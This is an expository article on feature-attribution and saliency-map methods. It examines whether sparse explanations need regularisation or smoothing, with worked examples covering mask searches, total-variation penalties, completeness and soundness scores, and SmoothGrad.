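# Minimality and hyperparameter dependence in feature attribution: do sparse explanations require regularisation or smoothing?

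## What do minimality and hyperparameter dependence mean, and why were they linked?

Feature-attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input mattered to that output. The features are usually the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Researchers often display an image's scores as a heat map over the picture, so the result is also commonly called a saliency map.

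Readers of these maps often want them small, since a map that highlights half of an X-ray doesn't help a radiologist much. To produce fewer or smoother marks, many methods penalise size, apply a blur, or average over noisy copies of the input. Someone has to choose how strongly to apply each of these. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) asked whether small explanations inherently require such settings, or whether only the methods built so far do.

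*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) has two examples that help clarify the terms. The first is a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, so an attribution for one image is a list of 784 scores, one per pixel. The second is a network that reads beer reviews and predicts how the reviewer rated the aroma, where an attribution gives each word a score.

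An explanation can also be a mask, which gives each feature a value from 0 to 1 for how much of it to keep. For example, a user can apply a mask of zeros and ones to keep a few strokes of a handwritten 9, remove the rest and run the network again. A network with 784 inputs still needs 784 numbers, so the user must replace each removed pixel with some other value, called the baseline. Black and blur are both common choices. Carter and colleagues used average values from the data, for words as well as pixels, partly because they found that zeros disturbed the predictions more.

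### Three meanings of "minimal"

Boggust and colleagues define minimality by how many unnecessary features receive a significant score. The definition doesn't specify what makes a feature unnecessary or a score significant, and researchers have interpreted both terms in conflicting ways.

In the simplest sense, a map is minimal if it has few non-zero scores. Counting them works for methods that output exact zeros. Gradients are rarely exactly zero, so the count for a gradient map can be close to the total number of pixels even when most scores are tiny, and a useful count requires a cutoff. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the formulas researchers use to grade explanations, describes a measure from Nguyen and Martínez (2020) called effective complexity, which replaces the cutoff on scores with a tolerance ε on the model's expected loss. It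 keeps the k features with the highest scores, lets the others vary, and reports the smallest k at which the expected loss stays below ε.

A map can also be minimal in the sense that a few features hold most of the total score. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, measure this by the ratio of the highest score to the mean. They first rescale the scores S so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which leaves one over the mean:

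$$S' = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{1}{S'_{\text{mean}}}$$

On bird photographs, the ratio was 5.28 for Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients, and 8.54 for Ablation-CAM, which weights the same maps by the effect of switching each one off.

This formula doesn't use the model's output, a limitation that Gomez and colleagues point out. To show why this matters, they took one finished map, multiplied all its scores by a constant and applied a softmax, a function that exaggerates differences. Increasing the constant changed the map from diffuse to tightly focused without changing the order of the pixels. Adjusting the contrast can therefore make a map more minimal in this sense without adding any information about the model. They meant the ratio to accompany measures of faithfulness, and it is hard to interpret on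 its own.

Researchers still use it: *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), on object detectors, defines sparsity this way. *H-Sets* (2026), on interacting groups of features in image classifiers, uses the Gini index instead, which is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single feature holds everything. The survey by Subhash and colleagues lists a third option, the entropy of the features' shares of the total, where lower means more concentrated. These measures can disagree about which of two maps is the more minimal. Take two invented maps over a ten-word sentence:

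| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | two of 0.5, eight of 0 | one of 0.82, nine of 0.02 |
| Non-zero scores | 2 | 10 |
| Max-to-mean ratio | 5 | 10 |
| Gini index | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.87 |

A is more minimal than B on every measure except the ratio. B gets the most minimal ratio possible for a ten-word map because the rescaling turns its nine small scores into zeros.

The remaining sense of "minimal" belongs to sets of features. A sufficient set is a set that preserves the model's output when the user removes everything else. Carter and colleagues write this as f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the input with only the features in S intact and τ is a threshold, such as a probability of 0.7 for the digit. There are three strengths of claim one can make about the size of such a set:

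- A minimum set has the fewest features of any sufficient set.
- A subset-minimal set contains no smaller sufficient set, though a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the input.
- A 1-minimal set stops being sufficient when any single member goes.

Suppose "wonderful" alone is enough for a positive aroma prediction, and "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple" are enough together but not in any smaller combination. The three fruits are then subset-minimal without being a minimum set. A set can also be 1-minimal without being subset-minimal if adding a feature can lower the model's output. For example, suppose a model responds to words roughly as a reader would, and "good", "not" and "bad" together are enough for a positive prediction. Removing "good" leaves the lukewarm "not bad", which falls short of the threshold. Removing "not" leaves two words with opposite effects, and removing "bad" leaves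 "not good". The set is therefore 1-minimal, but it isn't subset-minimal because "good" alone is enough. If adding features can only raise the output, the two notions coincide.

Carter and colleagues' paper uses all three strengths of minimality. They aim for a set of minimum size, write down subset-minimality as the formal criterion, and prove 1-minimality for the sets that their procedure, called sufficient input subsets, finds. They settle for 1-minimality because it takes far less computation to check. For a set of 20 features, checking 1-minimality takes 20 runs of the model, while checking subset-minimality can take about a million, one for every smaller set. The 1-minimality check also serves as a test of other methods' maps. It removes the salient features one at a time, and if the model's confidence stays above the threshold, the removed feature was unnecessary.

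A short list of high-scoring features may not be a sufficient set. When Carter and colleagues took the same number of words as in their own sets, but chose the top-ranked words from other attribution methods, the predictions on those words alone often fell far below the threshold.

### How many settings, and how much they matter

A hyperparameter, in this context, is a value that the user of an explanation method must set and the model does not supply. "Hyperparameter dependence" runs together two facts about a method: how many such values it has, and how much the explanation changes with them. They come apart easily. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline x⁰ to the input x. The score of feature i is

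$$(x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + a(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

and the user sets two things, the baseline and the number of steps for approximating the integral. With enough steps, adding more changes next to nothing. The baseline is another matter. If a pixel equals its baseline, the factor in front is zero and so is the score, whatever the model does with that pixel. Boggust and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which black pixels indicate a fracture: with the customary black baseline, integrated gradients marks the fracture as unimportant. Two settings, then, one nearly harmless and one that can erase the finding.

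It helps to sort hyperparameters by what they do.

**Penalty weights** set how heavily a method penalises size or roughness relative to fidelity to the model's output. A method that searches for a mask might minimise "loss in the model's output plus λ times the area kept", where λ is the penalty weight. Here λ sets how large a drop in probability counts the same as keeping one more pixel, and neither the model nor the user's question determines its value.

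**Definitional hyperparameters**, such as the baseline and the threshold τ, change the question. For example, the pixels that suffice for a probability of 0.7 may differ from those that suffice for 0.9, and both sets can be correct.

**Numerical hyperparameters**, such as step counts, sample sizes and random seeds, change only how the answer is computed. The result approximates a right answer, so the usual remedy for sensitivity to these settings is more computation.

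Smoothing strengths don't fit neatly into this scheme. SmoothGrad averages another method's scores over noisy copies of the input. The number of copies is numerical, but the noise level is strictly speaking definitional, because with more noise the scores describe the model's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood of the input. In practice, people treat the noise level much like a penalty weight and adjust it until the map looks clean.

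### The 2022 question and the evidence behind it

In the June 2022 version of their paper, Boggust and colleagues observed that minimality usually comes from regularisation (a penalty of the kind just described) or from smoothing. Both introduce hyperparameters, so more minimal methods tend to depend more on them. They asked whether this link is inherent or whether a future method could avoid it. The 2023 version, published under the title "Saliency Cards", drops the passage. Its example of a gap for new research is a different pair of properties, since none of the methods surveyed was both computationally efficient and usable without access to the model's internals. It still links minimality and hyperparameter dependence when it suggests that researchers with time for tuning might accept SmoothGrad's hyperparameters to get its minimality.

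The 2022 version sets twelve methods side by side. Condensed, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | What a score measures | Settings | Remarks on minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Change in output for a small change in the feature | None | Noisy |
| Input × gradient | The gradient times the feature's value | None | More minimal than plain gradients |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient along positive paths only | None | Dropping negative gradients helps |
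| Integrated gradients | Gradient accumulated from baseline to input | Baseline, steps | Can reduce some noise |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted internal feature maps | Layer, interpolation | Low-resolution result |
| SmoothGrad | Average of another method's scores over noisy copies | Noise, number of copies | Averaging helps |
| LIME | Weight in a simple model fitted around the input | Surrogate model, perturbations | Regularisation helps |
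| SHAP | Shapley value, a fair share of the output | Replacement values, linear model, regularisation | Regularisation helps |
| Meaningful perturbation | Membership of a small region whose removal changes the output most | Regularisation, noise, blur | Regularisation helps |
| Sufficient input subsets | Membership of a small sufficient set | Replacement values, threshold | Minimal by selection |
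| RISE | Average of random masks, weighted by the output | Masking value, mask generation | Upsampled masks favour connected regions |
| XRAI | Total attribution of an image region | Segmentation, attribution method | Scores whole regions |

This is weak support for a general law. The settings column lists which hyperparameters exist but not how much changing them alters the maps, so it covers only half of what "dependence" means. The last column mixes all the senses of "minimal" and consists mostly of remarks on how each method works.

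The 2023 version adds a summary of published test results. It lists no minimality result for LIME or SHAP, two of the three methods said to get their minimality from regularisation, and omits the third, meaningful perturbation. The summary therefore contains no test that supports the regularisation half of the claim. SmoothGrad passes based on a visual comparison in the paper that introduced it, and sufficient input subsets passes a test devised by its own inventors.

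The individual rows also give mixed evidence for the link. Plain gradients have no hyperparameters and fail on minimality, as the link would predict. Integrated gradients also fails, even though it needs a baseline, so having a consequential setting does not guarantee a small map. Input × gradient and guided backpropagation are weak counterexamples, since they appear to have no settings and get some credit for minimality. Multiplying by the input gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, exactly as a black baseline does in integrated gradients, but the method's inventors made that choice and the user can no longer see it. For guided backpropagation, the 2023 version lists the underlying gradient method as a setting and records the minimality result as inconclusive.

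The most important row is sufficient input subsets. The method meets the minimality criterion with two settings, a threshold for how much of the output must survive and a replacement value for removed features. A sufficient set cannot be defined without both, so the answer to the 2022 question depends on which settings count as hyperparameters. If these two count, minimality in the sense of sufficient sets can never be free of hyperparameters, and there is nothing left to investigate. If only penalty weights and smoothing strengths count, the method had already produced 1-minimal explanations without either in 2018, although Boggust and colleagues found its original algorithm prohibitively slow on a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

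## Why does a search for a small mask go wrong without regularisation?

The sufficient input subsets method removes pixels one at a time, which makes it slow on a full-size photograph. Optimising the mask directly is faster. Mask values can vary continuously between 0 and 1. Each step computes how the model's output changes with each value, then adjusts all the values at once to lower a loss, much as in training a network. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used 300 such steps per image in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Their method is the "meaningful perturbation" entry in the table above, and many later mask searches start from its objective.

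### Keeping and deleting

Fong and Vedaldi set up the search in two ways. Write x₀ for the image, m for the mask, Φ(x₀; m) for the image after the baseline has replaced whatever the mask removes, and f_c for the model's probability of class c. The preservation game looks for a small region that is enough for the class on its own:

$$\min_m \; \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m)\big)$$

The deletion game looks for a small region whose removal ruins the classification:

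$$\min_m \; \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m)\big)$$

The L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁, adds up absolute values, so the first term measures how much of the image the mask keeps or deletes. The penalty weight is λ. The two games can give very different regions. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give the example of a photograph of seals. Part of one seal's face, whiskers included, was enough for over 90% confidence, but a much larger region had to be removed before the classifier stopped recognising seals.

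With λ = 0, both games have a useless solution. The whole image usually scores about as well as any part of it, so a mask that keeps everything can solve the preservation game. A mask that replaces the whole image with the baseline can solve the deletion game. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained networks to produce masks and warn that, without regularisation, the network may likewise keep or remove the whole image.

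An objective that doesn't include size doesn't favour small masks, and this has little to do with neural networks. The user therefore has to add a size penalty or set a fixed budget of pixels, which a later section discusses.

### Adversarial masks

A size term on its own leads to a different failure, in which the mask changes the prediction without removing the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the deletion game should have removed a cup. The mask instead added structured swirls along the cup's rim, and the classifier no longer recognised the image. In another, the mask left a pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Dabkowski and Gal's mask for a photograph of a tabby cat changed the picture almost imperceptibly but still destroyed the prediction.

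Without regularisation, the search can produce adversarial masks, which get the wanted output by creating a pattern that the model reacts to and don't show where the original evidence was. A mask with intermediate values can create such patterns as well as erase parts of the image. A 224 by 224 mask has 50,176 adjustable values, and fading some pixels slightly more than their neighbours can produce almost any faint texture. The search also follows the model's gradients, which is how people construct adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to fool a network.

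The size term doesn't discourage any of this, because a faint texture removes very little of the image and so has a smaller size penalty in the deletion game than a mask that removes the object.

Even a mask with no intricate pattern can add evidence. For example, Dabkowski and Gal note that filling a removed region with green might suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe".

### What Fong and Vedaldi added

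Their remedy was to make intricate masks expensive, impossible or unreliable. The full objective for the deletion game is

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);M)\big)\Big]$$

The middle term is the total variation (TV) penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power β. M is an enlarged and blurred version of a coarse mask m. The last term averages the model's output over small random shifts τ between image and mask, because a pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixels stops working when the image moves.

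These are the published settings for the GoogLeNet image classifier:

| Setting | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gaussian blur, standard deviation 10 | Defines deletion; makes sharp artefacts harder to create than a flat colour or noise does |
| Size weight λ₁ | 0.0001 | Prevents deletion of the whole image |
| TV weight λ₂ | 0.01 | Makes intricate patterns expensive |
| TV exponent β | 3 | Sets the cost of sharp edges relative to gradual ones |
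| Mask resolution | 28 × 28, enlarged 8 times | Rules out fine patterns |
| Blur of the enlarged mask | 5 | Smooths what remains |
| Jitter | Random shifts of 0 to 3 pixels | Defeats patterns that need exact alignment |
| Starting mask | Smallest centred disc that achieves 99% of the drop from full blurring | Gives the search a starting point |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | Numerical |
| Steps | 300 | Numerical |

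Half of these ten settings exist only to prevent adversarial masks. The size weight is small by comparison. If the L1 norm runs over the coarse mask, as the formula suggests, deleting one of its 784 cells changes the objective as much as a 0.0001 rise in the class probability would, and deleting all of them changes it as much as a rise of about 0.08. The size term therefore does little to discourage deletion, and mostly affects which mask is selected from those that already ruin the classification.

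The exponent β affects how sharp the mask's edges are. If the mask jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbours, the penalty is 1 whatever β is. If it climbs in ten steps of 0.1, the penalty is still 1 when β is 1, but only 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01 when β is 3. Fong and Vedaldi's value of 3 therefore favours wide, soft edges, and anyone who wants to know which pixels belong to the explanation must also choose a cutoff.

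There is good evidence that the resulting masks aren't adversarial. Fong and Vedaldi blurred the finished masks further, converted them to on/off masks, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with blur, a constant colour or noise as the baseline. The class scores fell quickly with all three. A delicate pattern tuned to one baseline would be unlikely to keep lowering the scores after these changes.

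The numbers in the table are no safeguard on their own, though. The marks in the sky appeared with the same λ₁, λ₂ and β, but with a constant colour as the baseline. Fong and Vedaldi also changed λ₁ to 0.001 and β to 2 when they used the masks to locate objects. They noticed that the method failed to highlight very small objects, and they blame the size and TV terms for this. (A later section covers how far the maps change with such settings.)

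### Six pixels

A strip of six pixels is enough to show how the two penalties interact. Pixels 1 to 3 contain the object, and pixel 5 can produce an artefact that the model mistakes for it. The loss is 1 minus the model's score, plus *a* times the number of pixels kept, plus *b* times the number of on/off changes between neighbours. To keep the arithmetic short, compare only five of the 64 possible sets:

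| Pixels kept | Score | Size | Changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.99 | 6 | 0 | 0.01 + 6*a* |
| 1–3 (the object) | 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 0.05 + 3*a* + *b* |
| 1–2 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 + 2*a* + *b* |
| 5 (the artefact) | 0.92 | 1 | 2 | 0.08 + *a* + 2*b* |
| None | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

With no penalties, the full strip is the best mask. With only the size penalty added, the object is better than the full strip once 3*a* exceeds 0.04, which means *a* must be above about 0.0133. But the artefact is better than the object once 2*a* exceeds 0.03, which means *a* above 0.015. The object is the best mask only between those two values, a range so narrow that someone tuning *a* by hand would probably miss it. The artefact is best from 0.015 up to 0.91, and the empty strip is best beyond that.

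The smoothness penalty widens the window. At *a* = 0.05, the losses are 0.31 for the full strip, 0.20 + *b* for the object and 0.13 + 2*b* for the artefact. The object therefore has the lowest loss when *b* is between 0.07 and 0.11. Below that range, the artefact has the lowest loss. Above it, too much smoothing brings back the full strip, the result the size term was meant to prevent, because a strip with everything switched on has no changes to penalise.

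The right value of each weight also depends on the other. At *a* = 0.10, the object needs *b* between 0.17 and 0.26, so none of the values of *b* that worked at *a* = 0.05 work.

The smoothness penalty acts on the shape of a set, so it helps to the extent that artefacts are scattered and real evidence is not. If the artefact in the example were at pixel 6, at the end of the strip, it would have one on/off change instead of two, the same number as the object. Then *b* would cancel out of the comparison between them, and the search would again select the artefact for any *a* above 0.015. If the artefact at pixel 5 were instead real evidence, such as a hairline fracture, the scores would be unchanged and the same *b* would exclude it.

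### Training a network to produce the masks

Dabkowski and Gal accept the need for smoothness but object to searching afresh for every image. Such a search overfits, they argue: it finds whatever works on one picture, so it needs a large TV penalty to prevent artefacts, and the masks come out blurry. They instead trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures to output a mask in a single pass. Its training loss combines both games:

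$$\lambda_1 TV(M) + \lambda_2 AV(M) - \log f_c\big(\Phi(X,M)\big) + \lambda_3 f_c\big(\Phi(X,1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

Here X is the image, M is the mask and AV(M) is the mask's average value. The third term rewards masks that keep enough of the image for the classifier to recognise the class, and the last penalises masks that leave evidence for the class in the removed part.

The network could still learn to produce adversarial masks, but this is hard in practice because one set of weights has to produce patterns that work on a huge variety of pictures. Dabkowski and Gal describe the network as "some sort of a 'regulariser'". They also chose the baseline at random for each masked image, using a strong blur half of the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that no single pattern would reliably work.

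They compared methods by localisation error, the share of images in which a box around the mask doesn't overlap enough with the box that people drew around the object. On GoogLeNet, their network's error was 36.9%, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's search. These differences are modest, since using the same central box on every image gave an error of 46.3%. Localisation error also measures agreement with people about where the object is, which may not be the part of the image that the classifier relies on.

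A user of the finished network has no weights to set for a new image, but the developer has already set four (λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3), along with the network's design, a mask resolution a quarter of the image's, and the method for generating baselines. The published weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the terms they multiply. As printed, TV is a sum over pixels and area is an average, so one hard edge between two pixels would add a penalty of 10, while keeping the entire image would add 0.001. Presumably the code scales the terms differently.

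Phang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier to test which parts of such systems matter. With the classifier held fixed, maskers trained on a single objective had localisation errors of about 40 to 41%. Combining the two games, by training a masker both to keep the class recognisable and to leave the classifier as uncertain as possible about the removed part, lowered the error to 35.7%. Using an image generator to fill the holes realistically did not clearly improve localisation.

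These experiments don't isolate the effect of the TV penalty, because Phang and colleagues searched over size and TV weights together for each objective and reported the combination with the best localisation. The chosen values are still informative. With a fixed classifier and a single objective, the selected TV weight was 0.01 or 0.05. In one setting it was zero, and the masker still reached an error of about 34%.

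In that setting, Phang and colleagues kept training the classifier on masked images instead of holding it fixed. They trained the masker against a pool of the classifier's past versions, so a pattern that fooled one version might not fool the next. Zolna, Geras and Cho (2018) proposed the idea in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* to find masks that mark everything useful for classification in general. They give the example of two equally accurate classifiers, one using only the left half of the image and the other only the right. A mask for either classifier would cover one half, while a classifier-agnostic mask should cover both.

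So retraining can make the smoothness penalty unnecessary, but Phang and colleagues say that the resulting masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. The masks are also larger. With both games combined, the average mask value rose from 35.5% with the fixed classifier to 47.1% with the retrained ones, even though the localisation error fell to 33.4%. Localisation is a poor guide to minimality, since a mask that kept every image whole had an error of only 50.9%.

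### Blocking artefacts without smoothing

Is there a way to keep the original classifier and still do without TV? Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to explain evidence too fine for a smooth mask, such as capillary haemorrhages in medical images. Their method, FGVis, puts a constraint on the network's internal activity. If a neuron has activation h(x) on the original image and h(e) on the masked one, then for a non-negative h(x) the search must keep

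$$0 \le h(e) \le h(x)$$

with the inequalities reversed for negative activations. The constraint covers every layer with a nonlinearity except the final classification layer. If a neuron detects some feature, such as an edge or part of an object, the masked image can weaken that feature but can't introduce it where it was absent. During the search, FGVis filters out the gradients that would break this rule.

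Wagner and colleagues tested this on a photograph of an agama lizard. Starting from an empty mask, an unconstrained search found a faint pattern that the VGG16 network classified as a limousine. With the constraint, the search could produce a mask for "agama" but not for "limousine".

The constraint has no strength parameter to tune, and the masks have full resolution with a separate value for each colour channel. The L1 size term remains, and Wagner and colleagues choose its weight so that the explanation's score is comparable to the original image's. FGVis therefore shows that a search can avoid at least some adversarial masks without any smoothing. However, it needs access to every layer of the model and assumes that an inactive neuron carries no information.

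Later users haven't always found it sufficient. *HyenaPixel* (2024), a paper on image-recognition networks, uses FGVis to compare architectures and adds further regularisation by normalising the gradients, restricting the mask values to between 0 and 1, and adding noise to the input. The range restriction is part of the definition of a mask, but the noise means that someone again has to choose a strength.

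### A case for smoothness that doesn't depend on looks

So far, the evidence that a mask is adversarial has mostly been that it looks wrong, which can be misleading. Fong and Vedaldi's mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" seemed mistaken because it covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. But hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did, apparently because many training pictures for that class contain spoons.

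Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, therefore tried to justify smooth masks by referring only to the model. They borrowed two terms from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove a false one. Here the statement is "the model assigns label *a* to this image", and the mask serves as the proof. A method is complete if it finds a convincing mask for every label the model assigns, and sound if it finds none for the labels the model rejects.

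To measure how convincing a mask is, they keep its top-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey, and record the model's probability for the label. They average this over every possible number of kept pixels and call the result g. With f for the model's probability on the original image, and leaving out two small thresholds that stop tiny probabilities from dominating, the scores are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left\{\frac{g}{f},\,1\right\}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left\{\frac{f}{g},\,1\right\}$$

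They take the lowest score over the labels for each image and average over images.

One of their examples is a photograph that the model labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. With a TV weight of 0.001, their own mask search reaches g = 0.70 for "desk", but it also reaches 0.29 for "desktop computer", over twice what the model gives that label on the full image, so soundness is about 0.45. Raising the TV weight to 0.01 lowers "desk" only slightly, to 0.65, and cuts "desktop computer" to 0.15, which raises soundness to nearly 0.9.

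The same pattern holds across datasets. In these tests Gupta and colleagues used only the model's two most probable labels:

| Dataset | Setting | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No TV | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| | TV weight 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| | TV weight 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | No TV | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| | TV weight 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | TV weight 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
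| ImageNet | Neither TV nor a coarse mask | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| | Coarse mask only | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| | TV weight 0.01 only | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| | Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as slight. That is fair for the desk, but less so for ImageNet, where completeness drops from 0.97 to 0.76. The coarse mask and TV both contribute to the large gain in soundness.

Smoothness only partly solves the problem. In a harder CIFAR-10 test, which kept only 20 to 60% of the pixels, soundness was 0.10 without TV and 0.19 with a TV weight of 0.1. The threshold in that test makes 0.10 the lowest possible score, so without TV the search could find a mask with a nearly perfect score for some wrong label on almost every image. Even with TV, a mask for one picture of a bird reached 0.71 for "frog", although the model gave the unmasked picture at most a 0.00001 probability of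 being a frog.

A high soundness score also means little by itself. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a map of random numbers scored 0.69, above the 0.60 of Fong and Vedaldi's method, because a useless map can't support any label, right or wrong. Phang and colleagues' masker scored 0.84, but it returns the same mask whatever the label, so it never produces a mask meant to support a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", and found that their own method's soundness rose sharply when it also used the same mask for every label.

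### Features without neighbours

All of those experiments used images, in which neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object. Many models take inputs with no such structure. In a patient record, for example, blood pressure and age are neighbours only if their columns happen to be adjacent. Gupta and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TV that seems to cover such inputs.

Suppose a linear model predicts the positive class when the sum of the contributions wᵢxᵢ is above zero. If the model predicts "positive" but some contributions are negative, a search can keep only the negative ones and make the model predict the opposite label. A search that can pick any features is therefore complete but unsound. FGVis wouldn't help, since a linear model has no hidden neurons to constrain.

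If we shuffle the features into a random order and allow only unbroken intervals, which are the sets with at most two on/off changes, an interval of length L is a random sample of the contributions. The average contribution is positive, so the chance of a negative sum shrinks like e^(−cγ²L), where γ is the model's margin in favour of its prediction and c is a constant. There are fewer than d² intervals among d features, so once L is of order (log d)/γ², it is unlikely that any interval that long supports the wrong label.

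Because of the shuffling, adjacency carries no information in this proof. Intervals help only because there are few of them. Among 784 features there are 765 intervals of length 20 but more than 10³⁹ sets of that size, and a search over that many sets can find one that supports almost anything. Any short list of random sets, fixed without looking at the model, would work as well as the intervals. The theorem is a good argument for restricting the search, and smoothness is just one way to do that.

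The restriction also works against minimality, because it requires large sets of features. Take 1,000 features, of which 600 contribute +1 and 400 contribute −1, so that γ is 0.2 after scaling. Any one of the 600 is a sufficient set for "positive", and any one of the 400 is sufficient for "negative". Under a conservative standard bound of the kind used in the proof, intervals need nearly 500 features to bring the risk of supporting the wrong label below 5%. Soundness here depends on keeping a representative sample of the features, which is close to the opposite of a minimum set. The shuffle also adds a setting, since a different random order gives different intervals.

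The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer adjacent columns in a patient record. For images, it doesn't show how much of the measured gain comes from having fewer candidates and how much from objects occupying connected regions. One could find out by applying the TV penalty to random pairs of pixels instead of neighbours and checking whether soundness still rises, but Gupta and colleagues don't report such a test.

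Text falls somewhere in between. Words have neighbours, but a beer review might praise the aroma in its first and last sentences. A TV penalty would be larger for those two words than for two adjacent ones, even if the model relied on both pairs equally.

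## Does smoothing gradients make an explanation sparse?

The TV penalty smooths a mask across neighbouring pixels, whereas SmoothGrad smooths the model's response to small changes in the input. SmoothGrad doesn't compare neighbouring pixels, so it also works on inputs whose features have no neighbours, such as patient records. This does not settle whether its explanations are small.

### Why plain gradients look noisy

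A plain gradient map scores each pixel by its slope, the rate at which the class score changes with that pixel. On a photograph, the map is usually a scatter of bright specks, only roughly concentrated on the object. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the specks come from slopes that fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The class score is then a surface of flat facets, and its slope can jump where two facets meet. When Smilkov and colleagues changed an image very slightly in a random direction, it looked the same throughout and the classifier kept labelling it correctly, but the slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

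In the one-input model f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), for example, the sine term never changes the output by more than 0.1, but it makes the slope, 1 + 2 cos(20x), swing between −1 and 3. Where the slope is negative, the gradient suggests that the feature counts against the class, even though the output rises with x overall. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which taking a gradient amplifies each component of the model's response in proportion to its frequency. High-frequency components can therefore dominate an attribution map even if they hardly affect the output.

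The specks might also be accurate, if the network relies on scattered pixels. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists this among the earlier hypotheses. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still leaves open whether the specks are accurate, though it uses SmoothGrad to remove them.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Applied to plain gradients, SmoothGrad's average over N noisy copies of the input is

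$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+z_j), \qquad z_j\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2I)$$

Here s is the noise level, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each pixel. As N grows, the result approaches an expected value, and because the average of the slopes is the slope of the average,

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+Z)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E\big[f(x+Z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original model's output averaged over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of this smoothed model, without blurring the image itself.

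Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. The noise level matters more, because it determines which blurred model the map describes. They chose their recommended level by eye, at 10 to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and note that the ideal level depends on the image.

Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner in their experiments, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) builds Gaussian smoothing into the network itself. (A later section covers changes to training.)

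### Ripples and exact zeros

Gaussian averaging with noise level s multiplies the slope of a ripple of frequency k by exp(−k²s²/2). For the ripple above, k is 20, so a noise level of 0.15 leaves exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%, of its slope. The total slope then stays between 0.98 and 1.02, which is a much better description of a function that rises steadily by about 1 per unit.

This only works if the slopes are averaged with their signs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that an average of absolute slopes is not the gradient of any blurred model. With absolute slopes, the ripple's positive and negative slopes no longer cancel, so about 64% of the peak slope remains instead of 1.1%.

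Now take f(x) = max(0, x − 1), a single ReLU unit, at x = 0.5. The unit is off, so the gradient is exactly 0. After blurring, the slope equals the share of noisy copies that land above 1, where the unit is on:

| Noise level s | Slope of the blurred model | Chance that at least one of 50 copies lands above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.0004 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | Over 99.9% |

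So smoothing removes ripples but also turns exact zeros into non-zero scores. If "sparse" means few non-zero scores, SmoothGrad can only make the explanation less sparse here, and averaging over more copies of the input makes a non-zero score more likely.

If "sparse" means that a few pixels hold most of the total attribution, smoothing could make a map more or less sparse. It concentrates the scores by shrinking the specks in the background. But gradient maps also tend to have a few pixels with far higher values than the rest, and averaging can reduce those values too, which spreads the scores out.

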